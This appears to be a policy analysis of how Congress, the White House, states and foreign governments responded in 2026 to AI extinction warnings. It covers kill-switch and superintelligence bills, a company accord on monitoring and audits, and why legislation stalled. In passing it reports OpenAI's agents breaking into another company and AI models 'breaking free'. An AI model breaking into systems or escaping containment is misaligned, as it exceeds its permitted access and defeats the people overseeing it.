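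| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Make developers keep the ability to shut their systems down | Introduced 23 July; Lieu plans to keep pushing it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists | Announced 3 September, introduced later that month |
| AI Emergency Button Act | John Kennedy (R) | Require a kill switch controlled by the company | Rand Paul (R) blocked it on 16 September |
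| Senate bill on catastrophic risk | Amy Klobuchar (D), in talks with Ted Cruz (R) | Require developers to test models with government experts | Talks had stalled by 29 September |

The Senate talks on an AI safety bill showed how quickly momentum can fade. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Cruz called the danger "scary stuff" on television. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) described a plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill.

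On the same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reports that Cruz blocked it. Requests for unanimous consent on new and contested subjects nearly always fail, so the two blocked bills don't show how the Senate would have voted, only that no leader was willing to give either bill enough time for a vote.

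### The White House accord

Trump was asked on 10 September whether he was concerned about AI causing human extinction. He said he wasn't, and that his concern was failing to "win AI". Four days later he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax. But on 29 September he signed an accord on advanced AI with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord's one page of terms. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and have a board committee oversee the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI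 "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing.

Another two months passed before the accord had deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they also aimed to set minimum standards and hold each board committee's first meeting by 31 January 2027. It is therefore too early to know whether the companies will comply. A president who had dismissed the danger still got six companies to accept outside audits in principle, which Schumer's forums had not done. However, nobody outside a company can force it to act on what an auditor finds.

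Trump also created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton promised a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around early February. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), three agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during tests. The Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents about their safeguards and recent incidents. Because companies have to answer subpoenas, this was the most forceful federal response to the incidents, and the agency used its existing consumer protection powers to do it.

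### Laws and statements elsewhere

States enacted more than Congress did. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Gavin Newsom signed two California laws, one to certify independent evaluators of AI and the other to register AI auditors. California's legislature finishes passing bills at the end of August, so Coxon's warning did not affect their passage, though it might have made Newsom more willing to sign them.

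Abroad, 20 governments and the European Union adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026). Like the Bletchley declaration, such a call is a joint statement, not a law. A bill on kill switches and data centres also reached Australia's parliament that month. The Indian Express reported that the United States, by contrast, urged the G20 group of large economies to take a hands-off approach to AI.

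### After the midterm elections

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen have joined. One of its chairs, Don Beyer, had already warned about extinction.

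The new majority hadn't agreed on a plan by early December. Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not accepted the changes, so the most developed bipartisan bill may lose its Republican author. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which ideas would make it into a final law. By then, Sanders had called for treating AI as a national emergency, and a new group, Irreplaceable, had begun a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all development of the most advanced AI.

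The federal government did issue one new rule that autumn. In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres outside China. Leaders of both parties in the House also supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. These measures limit who can build advanced AI, which could matter for extinction risk, but their supporters mostly want to keep China behind. The restrictions may make American companies freer to race, or give them enough of a lead to slow down safely.

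### What caused the shift

News reports mostly credit Coxon. The policy adviser Sam Silverman told the Wall Street Journal that most politicians had never heard directly from a researcher before (*Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, republished by Hindustan Times). That would explain why so many spoke up in the same week. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that until then, many legislators had thought about AI mainly in connection with data centres.

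Coxon's warning can't have prompted the main bills. The FRONTIER Act and Lieu's kill switch bill were seven weeks old when he resigned, Sanders and Casar had announced their ban five days earlier, and work on the Senate bill was under way in July. He seems to have led many more politicians to speak about the issue, after a few of their colleagues had already written proposals.

The Hugging Face breach came before most of these bills and influenced some of them. In August, because of the breach, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam asked for rules on containing AI to be added to the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. The breach was also the kind of specific example of harm that Lieu had asked for in 2024. But Lieu introduced his bill two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, and Obernolte and Trahan had published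 a draft on 4 June with safety rules for the largest models. Legislators rarely write a bill in two days, so some of this work must have started for other reasons.

Neither the breach nor the testimony seems to have been enough alone. After the breach, most members of Congress said little for seven weeks. The August recess may partly explain this, though House members spoke up after Coxon resigned, when the House was also in recess. Insiders had also warned before, as Hinton did when he left Google in 2023, without prompting so many bills. A warning may persuade more people when they have recently seen an example of what it describes, as Engagious found in its focus groups. This is a guess, since there are only two episodes to compare. AI also became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, which could have caused the breach, the resignation and the politicians' alarm.

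The effect of earlier briefings is harder to assess. ControlAI had briefed dozens of congressional offices before the warnings, which may have helped legislators react faster in September. If so, briefed offices should have spoken sooner, or backed stronger measures, than similar offices that were not briefed. ControlAI could check this against its own list, though the offices that agreed to meet were probably more interested to begin with. Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about extinction. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Even if there had been a coordinated campaign, that would not explain why politicians responded to this one after ignoring others.

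Public opinion explains the timing poorly, because Americans were about as worried about extinction in spring 2023 as in spring 2026. The approaching election may still have mattered, since data centres had already made AI a campaign issue. If politicians were mainly seeking votes, those in close races should have spoken up more than those in safe seats, and interest should have dropped after 3 November. Interest does not seem to have dropped so far, but a party about to take control of Congress has reasons to announce plans anyway.

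Companies' interests explain what the proposals contain better than when they appeared. In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would require outside evaluations and override California's law on catastrophic risk. Under the draft, the government could ask a court to block a model only if the model created an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds and the override. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that technology companies were offering the government safety ideas to protect their federal contracts.

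Self-interest doesn't explain everything the insiders did. Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic to speak out. The company also told prospective investors in an October filing that its technology could pose existential risks, and that proposed laws might nationalise its systems or shut them down. Companies have to disclose risks when they sell shares to the public, so the filing is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, but it isn't an obvious sales pitch. A better test will come if a bill with real penalties is close to passing, because each company will then have to support it or lobby against it.

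The most useful evidence would be a dated record of what every member of Congress said and sponsored from spring 2026 onwards, matched with who had briefed them and how safe their seats were. Drafting records would show when work on each bill began. Researchers could assemble most of the public part from speeches, press releases and social media posts, but campaigners and companies would have to supply the record of private meetings.

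### Why attention stalled before becoming law

Republican leaders' most common argument was competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that emergency regulation would make America "lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. The argument has some force against a pause that binds only American companies, but much less against requiring kill switches or incident reports, which would slow companies down little. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, responded to the same rivalry by calling for urgent talks with China on safety rules.

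When Coxon resigned, the House had four working days left before the election, and Kennedy said that passing an AI bill before then "would be impossible" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). But a lack of time can't explain why Schumer's forums had produced no law in the previous three years. Eleven AI bills had cleared a House committee in July 2026 and were still waiting for a vote in mid-September, though leaders found time that month for a bill about who pays for data centres' electricity.

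Republicans controlled both chambers, and many were reluctant to contradict Trump. Michael Garcia, who left the government's cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that officials feared getting ahead of the president. He said technology executives phoned Trump to complain about possible new policies, which the administration then changed or dropped. The Democratic victory removes only part of this obstacle. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

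The legislators who wanted to act also disagreed about what to do. Sanders wanted a ban, Kennedy a kill switch and Obernolte audits. Paul objected to Kennedy's bill because it might cover search engines or software that checks prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead, and Kennedy refused because another study would cause more delay. Paul and Kennedy are both Republicans, so party control doesn't explain why the bill failed.

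The definition of superintelligence is another problem. Crowell & Moring's summary of the Sanders–Casar bill lists several signs of it, including the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, so the bill could cover existing models, depending on how many of these signs a system must show. Supporters may want that, but a senator who thinks superintelligence is far off would then be voting for something much more drastic than expected.

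Committee jurisdiction is another obstacle. AI affects defence, energy, jobs and consumer protection, so no single committee is in charge. Obernolte and Trahan's original draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into separate bills. A select committee could bring the work together, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own authority. The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supported a select committee because it could learn about AI "for me".

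The data centre bill suggests that these problems aren't limited to extinction risk. It dealt with electricity prices, which voters care about a great deal, and passed the House by 417 votes to 3. But CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reports that it failed in the Senate in late September, when 57 senators voted to advance it and 43 voted against. The parties agreed on the problem, but Democrats objected that the bill only asked state regulators to consider protecting consumers, rather than requiring them to do so.

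Forecasts for the new Congress differ. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP she saw "real dealmaking potential", because the public is more engaged and state laws are putting pressure on Washington. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts hearings and narrow measures, and says a comprehensive law may not be possible before the 2028 election unless there is a major AI incident.
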